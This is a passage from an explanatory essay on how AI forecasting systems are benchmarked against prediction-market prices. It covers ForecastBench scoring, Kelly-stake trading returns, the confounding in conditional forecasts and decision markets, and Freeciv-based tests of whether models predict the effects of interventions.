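| Superforecasters | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
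| Repeating the older price in the prompt | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| Baseline models given the price | about +0.025 | 68.1 |
| Baseline models without the price | about +0.158 | 51.5 |

The index can change even if nobody's forecasts do. In April 2026, Good Judgment correctly quoted 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. It fell because ForecastBench adds the market's average score to everyone's score, and that average had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077 as more questions resolved.

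Good Judgment had also calculated in April that the best AI system's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the same relative scores but the August average, it would have been only 33% larger. Repeating the due-date market price in April would have earned 76.3, slightly more than the best AI system earned. Cassi's newer system, which entered in May, was ahead of the market by August.

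Converting the Brier score to an index also introduced a minor flaw, because on a single question forecasters can expect a higher index if they exaggerate. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58 for saying 70% and 70 for saying 100%. In March 2026, after two readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew its claim that the Brier Index is strictly proper. ForecastBench converts the score only after averaging it over hundreds of questions, so forecasters have almost no reason to exaggerate and the ranking is the same as under the Brier score.

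### The copier line

Dominus calls the score a forecaster would get by repeating the market price the "copier line" and argues that ForecastBench should show it on its leaderboard. Dominus also compared the market price with all 527 forecasters that had at least 50 resolved market questions. To estimate how much each forecaster's relative score might vary by chance, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions, with repeats allowed. Of these forecasters, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

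The correction is necessary because some forecasters will beat the market by luck. On the uncorrected test, 437 forecasters were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might have been about equal to it. Even if none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would appear to have one, because the test produces a false winner 2.5% of the time. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that appeared to beat the market.

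Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't judge these figures by the author's reputation, but much of the method matches public documents. Bastani and colleagues confirm that ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty of a market question and that the prices in the prompts are about ten days old. Applying the Forecasting Research Institute's formula to Dominus's inputs gives the index values in the table. Outsiders can also repeat the analysis, because the benchmark publishes each set of forecasts a day after submission and starts releasing the resolved ones after two weeks, according to the Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The counts of 442 and zero are less certain because they come from Dominus's own resampling, reported in a forum post without peer review.

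The post misleadingly says that the 442 forecasters did worse than "the price they were handed". The calculation uses the price on the due date, which was about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. On the questions where both prices are known, the newer one scored better (0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older one), so a forecaster could improve on the price it received and still count as worse than the market. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 88% scored no better than the due-date price and 75% scored no better than the older one, with no allowance for chance in either figure.

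The experiment with baseline models needs fewer assumptions. ForecastBench runs these models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than the 50 they would get for always answering 50%. Adding the price raised their score to 68.1, with improvements in 29 of 30 runs. But they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their own reasoning made their forecasts worse than the price. The baseline models have no search tools, so this result doesn't apply to systems like Cassi's.

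### Cassi's result and the human forecasts

Cassi's system beat the due-date price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), which taken alone is fairly strong evidence of skill. The superforecasters' interval was 0.0016 to 0.0354 (p = 0.017). Dominus reports these results without correcting for multiple comparisons because others had already singled out both forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi's system when it claimed parity in July, and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters.

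This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the researchers recruited before anyone knew how well they would do. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute selected because it had reached the top of a leaderboard built from many of the same forecasts. If 90 independent forecasters had no real advantage over the market, at least one would get a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time.

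The corrected test, however, is very hard for a single good forecaster to pass. A forecaster needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to be the only one of 527 to pass, and 2,000 samples can't produce one below 0.0005. Cassi's system would have failed with more samples too, but it might pass if it kept the same lead over a little more than twice as many questions. The analysis is therefore good evidence that most AI forecasters on ForecastBench do worse than the market, but much weaker evidence that none does better.

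The superforecasters also saw market prices, since their question set included one for each of the 90 market questions. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Comparing them with AI systems is therefore fair in this respect, and both sets of scores measure what each group added to a price it already had.

The superforecasters' questions might also have favoured them, since forecasters generally do best against the market when the price is near 50%. Dominus adjusted for the mix of prices, and the superforecasters' lead barely changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Luck is harder to rule out because there were only 57 questions, all from one round.

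### Losing to the price and still adding to it

A forecaster can score worse than the market and still provide useful information that isn't in the market price. Suppose the price is 50% on every question, and a forecaster always says either 95% or 5% and is on the right side 65% of the time. It scores about 0.32, much worse than the market's 0.25, because it is far too confident. But someone who knew its record could replace 95% with 65% and 5% with 35%, and would then score about 0.23, better than the market.

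*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, measures this kind of contribution. The researchers fit a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then one that uses both the price and the forecast. The forecaster's contribution is the average improvement in the logarithmic score from the first formula to the second. Any extra number improves a formula's fit by chance, by about 1/(2N) on average for N questions, so the researchers subtract that amount.

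Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models' average contribution was 0.0012, meaning that adding a model's forecast to the market price typically raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about a tenth of a percent. The contribution didn't grow as newer models replaced older ones. Superforecasters contributed about 0.091 in July 2024, or roughly 10%. On the questions they answered, superforecasters contributed 0.087 more than the models, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

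The human result comes from a single round, and the market did unusually badly on those questions. The price scored 0.131 on the 56 questions the superforecasters answered but 0.069 on the 256 the models answered. (Dominus gives the market 0.1003 rather than 0.131, probably because Vaticinus used an older price.) Some of the superforecasters' contribution may also come from correcting a known bias in prices, such as bettors' tendency to pay too much for long shots. When Vaticinus corrected the price for bias on another set of questions, the price's Brier score improved from 0.056 to 0.047. The researchers call this improvement modest, but it is about half the superforecasters' lead over the market.

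The models in the study ran with simple prompts. Systems that outside developers submitted, often with search tools, contributed 0.004 on average, but almost nothing when their best round is excluded. The paper is a preprint from Vaticinus, which builds forecasting systems. Its result matches Dominus's for simple models but doesn't settle whether the best harnesses add anything to the market price.

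Models can become better forecasters without adding any information to the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that on market questions, models without access to prices or tools were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, more than twice as fast as models with prices. They were getting better at inferring what traders already knew. That improvement is useful to a safety assessor, or to a customer whose question has no market, but it doesn't help someone who can look up the price.

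When all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't make a leaderboard reward original information. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market beat all 130 model versions tested. GPT-4o with the price in its prompt ranked first among them, and 14 of the top 15 had received the price.

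### What an accurate forecast is worth in a bet

Trading seems to solve this problem, because a trader can't profit by repeating the price. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a trader who forecasts exactly 60% can expect to earn ten cents a contract when the price is 50 cents, but nothing when the price is 60 cents.

The trader must also decide how much to bet. If the trader stakes a fraction f of the account at 50 cents, a win multiplies the account by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because gains and losses multiply over a series of bets, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

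0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is largest when f is 0.2, where it equals 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020, or about 2% a bet. Gamblers call this value of f the Kelly stake. For a trader who believes the probability is p when the price is m, the Kelly stake is (p − m)/(1 − m).

The Kelly stake is best only if the trader's belief is correct. The table shows what happens to traders who set their Kelly stakes from different beliefs when the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%.

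| Trader's belief | Share of account staked | Expected log growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 40% | −0.2% |
| 80% | 60% | −8.5% |

The last two traders are right that the contract is underpriced, but they lose money in the long run because they overestimate how underpriced it is. A trader who forecasts 70% is exactly as far from the true probability as the market is, and roughly breaks even.

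When a trader uses Kelly stakes, the logarithm of the account balance grows by the trader's head-to-head score against the price, divided by 100. So systems that bet this way on the same questions at the same prices, with no fees, will finish in the order of their logarithmic scores. In practice, rankings by accuracy and by returns can differ because traders choose which questions to bet on, when to buy and how much to stake.

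### Turning $35 into $1.94 million

One trading claim comes from Preseen, whose co-founder reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. The account grew about 55,000-fold, a log growth of 10.9 (natural log). At an expected log growth of 0.020 per bet, that would take about 540 bets, or two or three a day.

An average advantage of ten percentage points on every bet would be impressive, but the total is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the true chance were 55% instead of 60%, expected growth would fall to 0.5% and the trader would need about 2,200 bets. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices added two cents to the cost of each contract, the trader would need about 845 bets instead of 540. Even with this skill, one standard deviation of bad luck over the 540 bets would have left the account with about $19,000 instead of $1.94 million.

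A trader with no skill could, in principle, get the same result. Fair bets don't change gamblers' average money, so on average at most one gambler in 55,000 can multiply their money by 55,000. If a million people kept gambling until they either reached that multiple or went broke, up to about 18 of them could be expected to succeed. Hürriyet Daily News reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket. Very few of them can be gambling this recklessly, but news reports leave out the people who lost their whole $35.

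Selection matters here because the account became news only after it had won. Hindustan Times describes its return as the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. The full list of trades would help to separate luck from skill. Hundreds of moderate wins across unrelated markets would be strong evidence of skill. Winning sixteen even-odds bets in a row, each with the whole account staked, would produce a similar total but provide almost no evidence of skill.

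Preseen's other results make some skill likely. According to Astral Codex Ten, its bot beat every human in Metaculus's Market Pulse competition, whose questions were all about finance. But at the time of that report, one of its bots had dropped to 40th place in the summer Metaculus Cup.

A profit can also come from speed. Suppose a government office publishes an inflation figure that settles a contract, and the price takes ten minutes to adjust. A bot that reads the figure in the first minute can buy at the old price with almost no risk. Its profit comes from reading quickly and is little evidence that it could have predicted the figure a month earlier. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks speed and diligence explain much of the money AI systems make. A skilled person may spend hours finding one mispriced market, while a bot can bet on hundreds every week.

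Many of these markets are also thin, so a fairly small purchase moves the price. Alexander estimates that a trader can invest only a few thousand dollars in a typical mispriced market before the price corrects. The Kelly calculation does not account for this limit, and a 20% stake near the end of the run would have been well over $300,000.

If the trader could instead never stake more than $5,000, the same ten-point advantage would bring the account to $25,000 after about 330 bets. From then on, every stake would be $5,000 and earn $1,000 on average, so the remaining $1.9 million would take about 1,900 more bets. The total of roughly 2,200 bets is about ten a day, which is easy for a bot but very difficult for a person working alone.

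Thin markets also make past profits a poor guide to future ones. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same amount again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's systems were competing for the rest. The profit is evidence that some Kalshi prices were wrong and that Preseen found them, but the bot might have no advantage over the price of a heavily traded election contract.

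The accounts of the trading also differ on how much the AI did. Alexander writes that the founder credited his AI with the profit, whereas Hürriyet Daily News names the trader as Theo Summer and says he "used AI tools". Neither explains who chose the markets or set the stakes. If Summer made those decisions, the profit came from a person and an AI system working together.

FutureSearch's public result is much more modest. Hindustan Times reported in September that the company's Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000. A trader with no skill who placed 100 independent even-money bets of $1,000 each would often gain or lose about $10,000, so a $6,000 gain over one summer is very little evidence either way about forecasting skill.

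### Accuracy and returns in trading benchmarks

A benchmark can avoid selecting for winners by choosing its traders before anyone knows the results, as Zhang and colleagues did in Prediction Arena. But Prediction Arena's account balances still depend on timing and bet size as well as forecasting skill.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark from the University of Chicago, lets researchers compare accuracy and returns more directly because it asks each model for probabilities. It concentrates on heavily traded Kalshi events, according to the university's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*. Prices for these events should be harder to beat than those in the thin markets where bots find easy profits. The benchmark ranks models by Brier score by default and also reports calibration and market returns.

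In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on Prophet Arena, the models' Brier scores fell between 0.18 and 0.22, and the leading commercial models scored about the same as the market. They did better than the market baseline on calibration and returns, but the paper still concludes that profiting against prediction markets is difficult for current models. A model's return depends heavily on the prices at which it wins or loses. A correct bet at 10 cents earns a profit of nine times the stake, compared with a ninth of the stake at 90 cents. The returns therefore had wide confidence intervals, so the ranking of models by return is too uncertain to show whether it differs from their ranking by accuracy.

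A system's benchmark score and its trading profit are likely to differ somewhat, because a benchmark requires an answer to every question, while a trader can ignore most of them. A system that forecasts ten obscure markets very well and the other 490 badly would have a poor Brier score but could still make money by trading only those ten. If a system copied every market price, it would score well and earn nothing.

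Different trading rules can also produce different returns from the same forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* replayed past markets with the same forecaster and varied the rules for choosing bets, setting stakes and limiting risk. Some rules produced substantially better results than others, although the sample was modest.

In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a backtest in which programs trade on recorded markets, an agent built on the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost more money than one that traded at random, mainly because the random agent traded less. A ranking by profit would put the random agent ahead of the GPT-4.1 nano agent, although the random agent made no forecasts.

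Organisers could separate skill at forecasting from skill at choosing bets and stakes by recording each system's probability and the available price at the same moment, then applying identical stakes to every system. Any difference in returns would then come from the forecasts and luck. If they also published each system's actual trading results, readers could see how much its own choice of bets and stakes had added or lost.

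## Whether skill at predicting events extends to the effects of actions

A city deciding whether to introduce a road charge needs to know how the charge would affect traffic. It can estimate this effect by forecasting traffic with and without the charge and taking the difference. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the city will either introduce the charge or not.

Suppose a system forecasts that a city will have 90,000 cars a day with a congestion charge and 100,000 without it. The city introduces the charge and counts 90,000. The first forecast was correct, but the estimated reduction of 10,000 cars may still be completely wrong, because a new railway line might have reduced traffic to 90,000 even without the charge.

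In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis had language models forecast outcomes under a Kamala Harris win and under a Donald Trump win in the 2024 American presidential election. After Trump won, nobody could score the forecasts for a Harris presidency. Ghenis knew of no backtests measuring how accurate models are on questions of this kind.

Collecting thousands of these forecasts wouldn't solve the problem. The record would show how well the system predicts traffic in cities that chose a charge and in cities that didn't, but the cities that chose a charge probably had worse traffic to begin with.

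### How a perfect forecaster can mislead a voter

In this invented election, the state of the economy affects both the vote and the risk of recession, but the winner does not influence whether a recession follows.

| | Weak economy | Strong economy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this economy | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the opposition wins | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of recession, whoever wins | 50% | 10% |

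In 100 such elections, the opposition would win about 60, 40 in weak economies and 20 in strong ones. Recessions would follow 20 of the wins in weak economies and 2 of the wins in strong ones, which is 22 out of 60, or 37%. The opposition would lose the other 40 elections, 10 in weak economies and 30 in strong ones, and recessions would follow 8 of the 40 losses, or 20%.

A perfect conditional forecaster would therefore give a 37% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses. If someone imposed the winner regardless of the economy, the risk would be 30% either way, so a voter would be wrong to conclude from these forecasts that electing the opposition raises the risk by 17 percentage points. Statisticians call the economy a confounder because it influences both who wins the election and whether there is a recession.

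The two kinds of forecast differ in how they weight the possible economies. With z for the state of the economy, X for an opposition win and Y for a recession,

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) × P(z|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) × P(z)

where Σ means adding up over the weak and the strong economy. Two thirds of opposition wins happen in weak economies, so the conditional forecast gives the weak economy a weight of two thirds. The causal forecast gives it a weight of one half, because imposing a winner reveals nothing about the economy.

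Confounding can even reverse the apparent effect. Suppose the opposition's policies would reduce the risk of recession by five points in either economy, to 45% and 5%. The true risk is then 25% under the opposition and 30% under the government. The correct conditional forecasts, however, are 32% if the opposition wins and 20% if the government wins, so the opposition appears to increase the risk by 12 points.

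Scoring makes this harder to notice. In the original example, a forecaster who answered 30% to both conditional questions would be exactly right about the election's effect, but its expected Brier score would be worse than the conditional forecaster's by 0.004 after an opposition win and by 0.01 after a loss. This scoring is correct, because the questions were about P(Y|X). Developers who select systems by their scores on such questions will therefore favour the ones that make good use of confounders.

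One remedy is to ask about the confounder too. FRI staff told Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. In the example, the forecaster would give the risk of recession for each winner in each economy. The answers would be 50% for both winners in a weak economy and 10% for both in a strong one, which correctly implies that the winner doesn't affect the risk. Ten yes-or-no variables would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though Astral Codex Ten reports that no studies have measured how well it works.

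This method depends on choosing the right variables. Omitting an important confounder leaves the bias in place, and adding the wrong variable can hide a real effect. For example, a road charge works partly by moving drivers onto buses. If a forecaster compares only cities with the same number of bus passengers, the comparison will miss much of the charge's effect. The forecaster therefore needs to know a good deal about what causes what to combine the conditional forecasts correctly.

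### Markets that depend on a decision

A decision market lets people bet on an outcome under each of several options. Once the decision-maker chooses an option, the organisers refund the bets on the others. A government or company could compare the prices and pick the option that traders expect to turn out best.

The prices have the same fault as the conditional forecasts. A contract might pay a dollar if a recession follows the election and refund the buyer if the opposition loses. A trader who knows that the winner has no effect on the economy should still pay up to 37 cents, because recessions follow 37% of opposition wins. At a price of 30 cents, the trader would expect to make nearly seven cents on each contract that isn't refunded. Well-informed traders therefore push the price towards 37 cents, the figure that misleads the voter.

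Refunds can also discourage traders from correcting a bad price. Suppose a council promises to adopt whichever of two traffic schemes has the higher market price. Scheme A trades at 70 cents and scheme B at 50, but one trader knows that A has only a 40% chance of success, while B's price is right. The trader can profit by selling A, but only if the council adopts it. Selling enough to push A below 50 cents would make the council choose B, and trades on A would be refunded. If acting alone, the trader does best by stopping at 51 cents, so the council adopts the worse scheme.

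The main proposed fix is to make some of the decisions at random. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* credits a 2022 essay by the blogger Dynomight, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, with listing this fix and others, such as waiting for a natural experiment or controlling for confounders. FutureSearch considers all of them partial solutions.

Suppose a foundation receives 400 applications for small grants. It announces that coin flips will decide 20 of them, without saying which, and that only bets on those 20 will count. Strong applicants are no more likely than weak ones to win a coin flip, so any difference between the prices for "funded" and "rejected" reflects the effect traders expect the money to have. Traders can't affect which bets count, so they have no reason to leave a bad price uncorrected. The foundation can use the prices to decide the other 380 applications.

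Refunding the bets on those 380 is essential. If a coin flip decided one in ten of the invented elections but bets on all of them counted, the correct price after an opposition win would fall only from 37 cents to 36 cents.

To get this information, the foundation has to fund about ten applicants at random, some of whom it would otherwise have rejected. Traders also get most of their bets refunded, so they need larger stakes or prizes to make careful research worthwhile. These drawbacks may be acceptable for small, frequent decisions. But no legislature will decide at random whether to go to war, and a reliable causal forecast would be most valuable for large decisions like that.

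Even ordinary conditional markets are uncommon. Astral Codex Ten blames the trouble of refunding everyone and the greater popularity of betting on sport.

### Asking an AI system about the effect

An AI forecaster doesn't need a contract that pays out, so a user can ask it directly what a decision would cause. But it is hard to make sure that it answers that question and not the conditional one, which is how likely an outcome is given that the decision is made.

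In an example from FutureSearch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI disaster causing more than a billion dollars in damage. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI models, and 8% if it didn't. A policymaker might think the law would make a disaster almost eight times as likely.

The model's explanation was quite different. It put the law's chance of passing at 1.5%, on the grounds that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. This may be an excellent conditional forecast, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the law would help. It would also be very hard to check, because if the 1.5% estimate is right, such a law would pass in only about one of every 67 similar cases.

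FutureSearch now sells "decision forecasts" that are meant to avoid this problem. The company prompts the model to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome separately for each option. Other people may react to the decision. For instance, a public donation may attract more donors. The company says these forecasts are causal when one person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse.

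These conditions matter because a forecaster may otherwise learn something from the decision itself. In the election example, a forecaster who already knows that the economy is weak will give a 50% chance of recession whoever wins, because it learns nothing more about the economy from the result. Similarly, a forecaster who knows everything the grantmaker knows about an applicant learns nothing new from the grantmaker's decision. But if the grantmaker has also met the applicant and didn't mention it, a decision to fund suggests that the meeting went well, so the forecast is confounded again.

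The company describes its method as practical rather than theoretical and admits that it doesn't fix the pause law example. It believes the method works about as well as a great human forecaster, but it bases this on reading the model's reasoning and gives no scores. The track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, so a customer who trusts the causal forecasts because of that record is assuming that skill at predicting events extends to predicting the effects of actions, which still needs testing.

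FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a more modest technique, which is to forecast all the branches in a single run to stop them drifting apart. This helps because the same program can give quite different answers each time it runs. If each forecast typically varies by five points, the difference between two separate forecasts will vary by about seven, which could look like an effect when there is none. Forecasting the branches together reduces this noise, but the same misunderstanding can still affect both.

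Conditional forecasts can be useful as alarms even when they aren't causal. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that independent AI systems with access to AI companies' code should regularly estimate the risk of disaster if current development continues. A high enough estimate would trigger government oversight. Abaluck accepts that regulators would ideally want to know how each possible regulation would change the risk, but he argues that the simpler forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which.

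This argument is strongest when the condition is that everybody carries on as planned, because the conditional forecast is then almost an ordinary one. It is weaker for the proposal's own example, the risk of a biological disaster if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced safeguards. OpenAI might be most likely to do that if its tests had shown the model to be harmless. A good conditional forecast would then be low, and would badly understate the danger of removing safeguards from a model that needed them.

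### Results on conditional questions

A system must at least be able to handle conditional questions to build good causal forecasts from conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the models that did badly in FRI's earlier test didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. FRI staff think current systems are still worse at such questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether these systems are better than an average intelligent person. The staff expected a new experiment to measure this better within a few months.

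This account includes no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. Part of the gap could also arise because conditional questions are harder, since a forecaster has to understand two events and the connection between them. A fair test would give people and AI systems the same conditional questions.

In the early version of ForecastBench, only the models answered questions about pairs of events. People forecast each event separately, and the organisers calculated their answers for each pair as if the two events were independent. Under that assumption, P(Y|X) always equals P(Y), so a person who knew that a recession and a stock-market record are connected would be assigned an answer that ignored the connection. The organisers acknowledged that this put people at a disadvantage. By October 2025, the benchmark had two question types, which Bastani and colleagues describe, and neither included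 such pairs.

Software could soon produce many more conditional questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* proposes questions about whether an outcome will occur if a government enacts a policy, and calls these perhaps the most promising extension of its system. Such questions would be a good test of conditional forecasting, but governments don't enact policies at random, so high scores wouldn't show that a system can predict the policies' effects.

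### Replaying a saved game

In a computer game, a researcher can see what would have happened otherwise by saving the game, changing one thing, and letting both versions continue.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology, trade and fight. The computer plays all of them. A forecaster receives a report on the world at turn 60, with maps and about 300 lines of text on subjects such as each civilisation's government, cities and treasury. It then answers questions about later turns, such as how many cities the Komi will have at turn 240. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their forecasting errors had other causes.

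The intervention experiments either switched a civilisation's government to a Republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. That is a large sum at this stage of the game, since the richest civilisation in a sample world had 455. The researchers asked each model for one forecast without mentioning the change and another that took it into account, then scored both against what happened in the altered game.

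They call the improvement from the first forecast to the second the intervention gain. All nine models they compared had positive average gains, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the Republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. The paper doesn't give the unit, so the size of these gains is hard to judge.

A positive gain shows that learning about the change made the forecast more accurate, but it doesn't show that the model estimated the effect correctly. Suppose a civilisation will have 800 gold at turn 90 whether or not it becomes a Republic. A model first forecasts 500 gold, then raises this to 700 after learning that the civilisation becomes a Republic, because it assumes republics are rich. The gain is positive because the forecast is closer to the truth, but the model has predicted an effect of 200 gold when the actual effect is zero. To measure the effect, the researchers would also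 need to compare the altered game with the unaltered one.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether models react to any sentence that begins with "if". Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, so the wording alone made almost no difference. When the condition was the real change to a Republic, its score was 0.360. This is good evidence that the model responded to the content of the condition, but it responded poorly. Its score was much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the same as for giving 40% to every event that happened.

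Opus 4.5 wasn't one of the nine models with positive gains, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that a model's gain is little evidence of whether its forecasts are good. Lee and colleagues present the interventions as demonstrations, not a full benchmark, and there is no human baseline for them. Ten people made ordinary forecasts about the game, and even their average forecast was no better than assigning every possible answer the same probability.

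### Direction and size

A larger study, *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), also used Freeciv, with 475 worlds, eleven language models and eleven kinds of intervention. Some interventions changed a civilisation's treasury or cities, while others changed hidden features, such as its attitude towards its neighbours. The researchers ran each saved game with the real change, with no change, and with a placebo change that should make practically no difference.

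The models forecast the same quantities with and without each change, so the difference between their two forecasts is the effect they predicted. The researchers compared it with the difference between the two games, using a score they call capture:

capture = 1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the true effects)

Perfect predictions have a capture score of 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. Suppose three changes have true effects of +10, −4 and +6, and a model predicts +30, −10 and +12. The model gets every direction right, but its absolute errors total 32 and the absolute true effects total only 20, so its capture score is 1 − 32/20 = −0.6.

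The table shows the results for four of the models. Ordinary forecasts score 0 if they are no better than extending past trends, and forecasts of direction score 0 if they do only as well as chance. The expert system is GPT-5.6 Sol with tools, a manual of the game's rules, and patterns from 447 other worlds.

| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effects | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
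| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| Expert system | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. If chance means 50% here, the best direction score, 0.33 for Opus 5, corresponds to about 65% correct. But all eleven had negative capture scores in this setting, so always predicting no effect would have produced smaller errors than any of them did. Randomness in the games can't explain the negative scores. Reloading a game can change its random events, which would limit even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game to about 0.39, but predicting no effect would still have scored 0.

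The models' main fault was overreaction. Depending on the model, between 17% and 35% of the predictions in the right direction were more than twice as large as the true effect. Other predictions were too small, so halving every prediction wouldn't fix the problem. Most models also changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change. Opus 5's average response to a placebo was 88% as large as its response to a real change. Opus 4.5 ignored the placebo in ForecastBench-Sim, but that placebo was a condition with no content. In this test, the models read about an actual change to the game and apparently assumed that it must matter.

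The city's decision often depends on the size of the effect. A road charge that reduces traffic by 20% may be worth the cost of the cameras and staff, while one that reduces it by 1% probably isn't. If a system predicts only that traffic will fall, the city can't learn from it which of these effects to expect.

Li and colleagues conclude that strength in ordinary forecasting doesn't reliably extend to predicting interventions. GLM-5.3, for example, was the best of the eleven models at ordinary forecasts of quantities but among the weaker ones at predicting direction. Still, the results don't show that the two skills are unrelated. Across all eleven models, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.75 between ordinary forecasts and capture, and only about 0.3 between ordinary forecasts and direction. Eleven models is a small sample, and the higher correlation may partly reflect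 cautious predictions, because a model that predicts small effects avoids large errors even with no information about causes.

As in the forecasting tournaments, the harness made a large difference. With the manual and tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and its response to placebos fell to 14% of its response to real changes. It also predicted better when it wrote a small simulation of the game and ran it 50 times.

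### Whether better forecasters give better advice

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' advice helped another AI system play. The player always used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In 36 worlds, the researchers compared plans the player had reviewed by itself with plans it had revised on advice from one of four models. They ran each plan four times, for 20 turns each time.

Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the player's civilisation score by 1.40 points on average, advice from Opus 5 raised it by 1.28, and advice from a second copy of the player's own model raised it by 0.19. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but its advice lowered the score by 0.66. In one game, the player had misread a conditional probability of losing as a certainty. Opus 5 corrected the mistake and advised the player to spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities.

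Li and colleagues argue that useful advice depends more on predicting the effects of interventions and inferring hidden facts, such as an opponent's intentions, than on ordinary forecasting. Their results support the claim about hidden facts, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were the best of the four advisers at inferring. The claim about interventions is doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most helpful advice despite scoring lowest overall at predicting their effects. Kimi K3's results were also inconsistent. In a longer experiment over 150 turns in 76 worlds, the player did better on average with Kimi K3's help than without any. Because the study compared only four advisers, it mainly shows that the best forecaster isn't always the best adviser.

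### From a game to a city

Astral Codex Ten defends the use of Freeciv by arguing that, although the real world is harder to forecast than the game, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in both. If so, a model that does much worse on interventions than on ordinary questions in the game will probably also do so in the real world.

Some evidence links forecasting skill in the game to forecasting skill in the real world. Models that did well on ordinary yes-or-no questions in ForecastBench-Sim also tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. Overall scores on CivWorldBench had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with real-world forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison included only four to six models. With five models, a correlation of 0.79 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. More importantly,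 all these comparisons use real-world records of ordinary forecasts, so they can't confirm that a model that predicts the effects of interventions well in Freeciv would also predict the effects of a road charge well.

The game is easier to forecast than a real city because its rules are fixed, the report describes most of what matters, and the opponents are simple programs. In a real city, drivers might avoid a road charge by switching to side streets or registering their cars elsewhere, and shopkeepers might persuade the council to abandon it after a year. Lee and colleagues warn that skill measured in their benchmark may not transfer to worlds with opponents who adapt as people do. The forecaster in the game also knows exactly what the intervention is and that nothing else has changed. Someone studying real road charges has to work out which changes in traffic the charges caused, a skill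 the game doesn't test.

In other ways, the game may be harder, because language models have probably read much less about Freeciv than about road charges in London, Stockholm and Singapore. Li and colleagues had also modified the game so that civilisations' personalities had more influence and wars could end in ceasefires, which may have made some of the models' knowledge of it wrong. The models did better with a manual, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the poor results. A model might therefore predict the effects of a well-studied policy better than its Freeciv scores suggest, but those of a new policy about as badly as it did in Freeciv.

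Other simulations could reduce the dependence on one game. Lee and colleagues suggest epidemic models and simulated societies of AI agents. But a simulation can only score a forecast against its designers' assumptions. If the designers of an epidemic model assume that everyone obeys a lockdown, a forecaster who correctly expects many people to break the rules will get a worse score.

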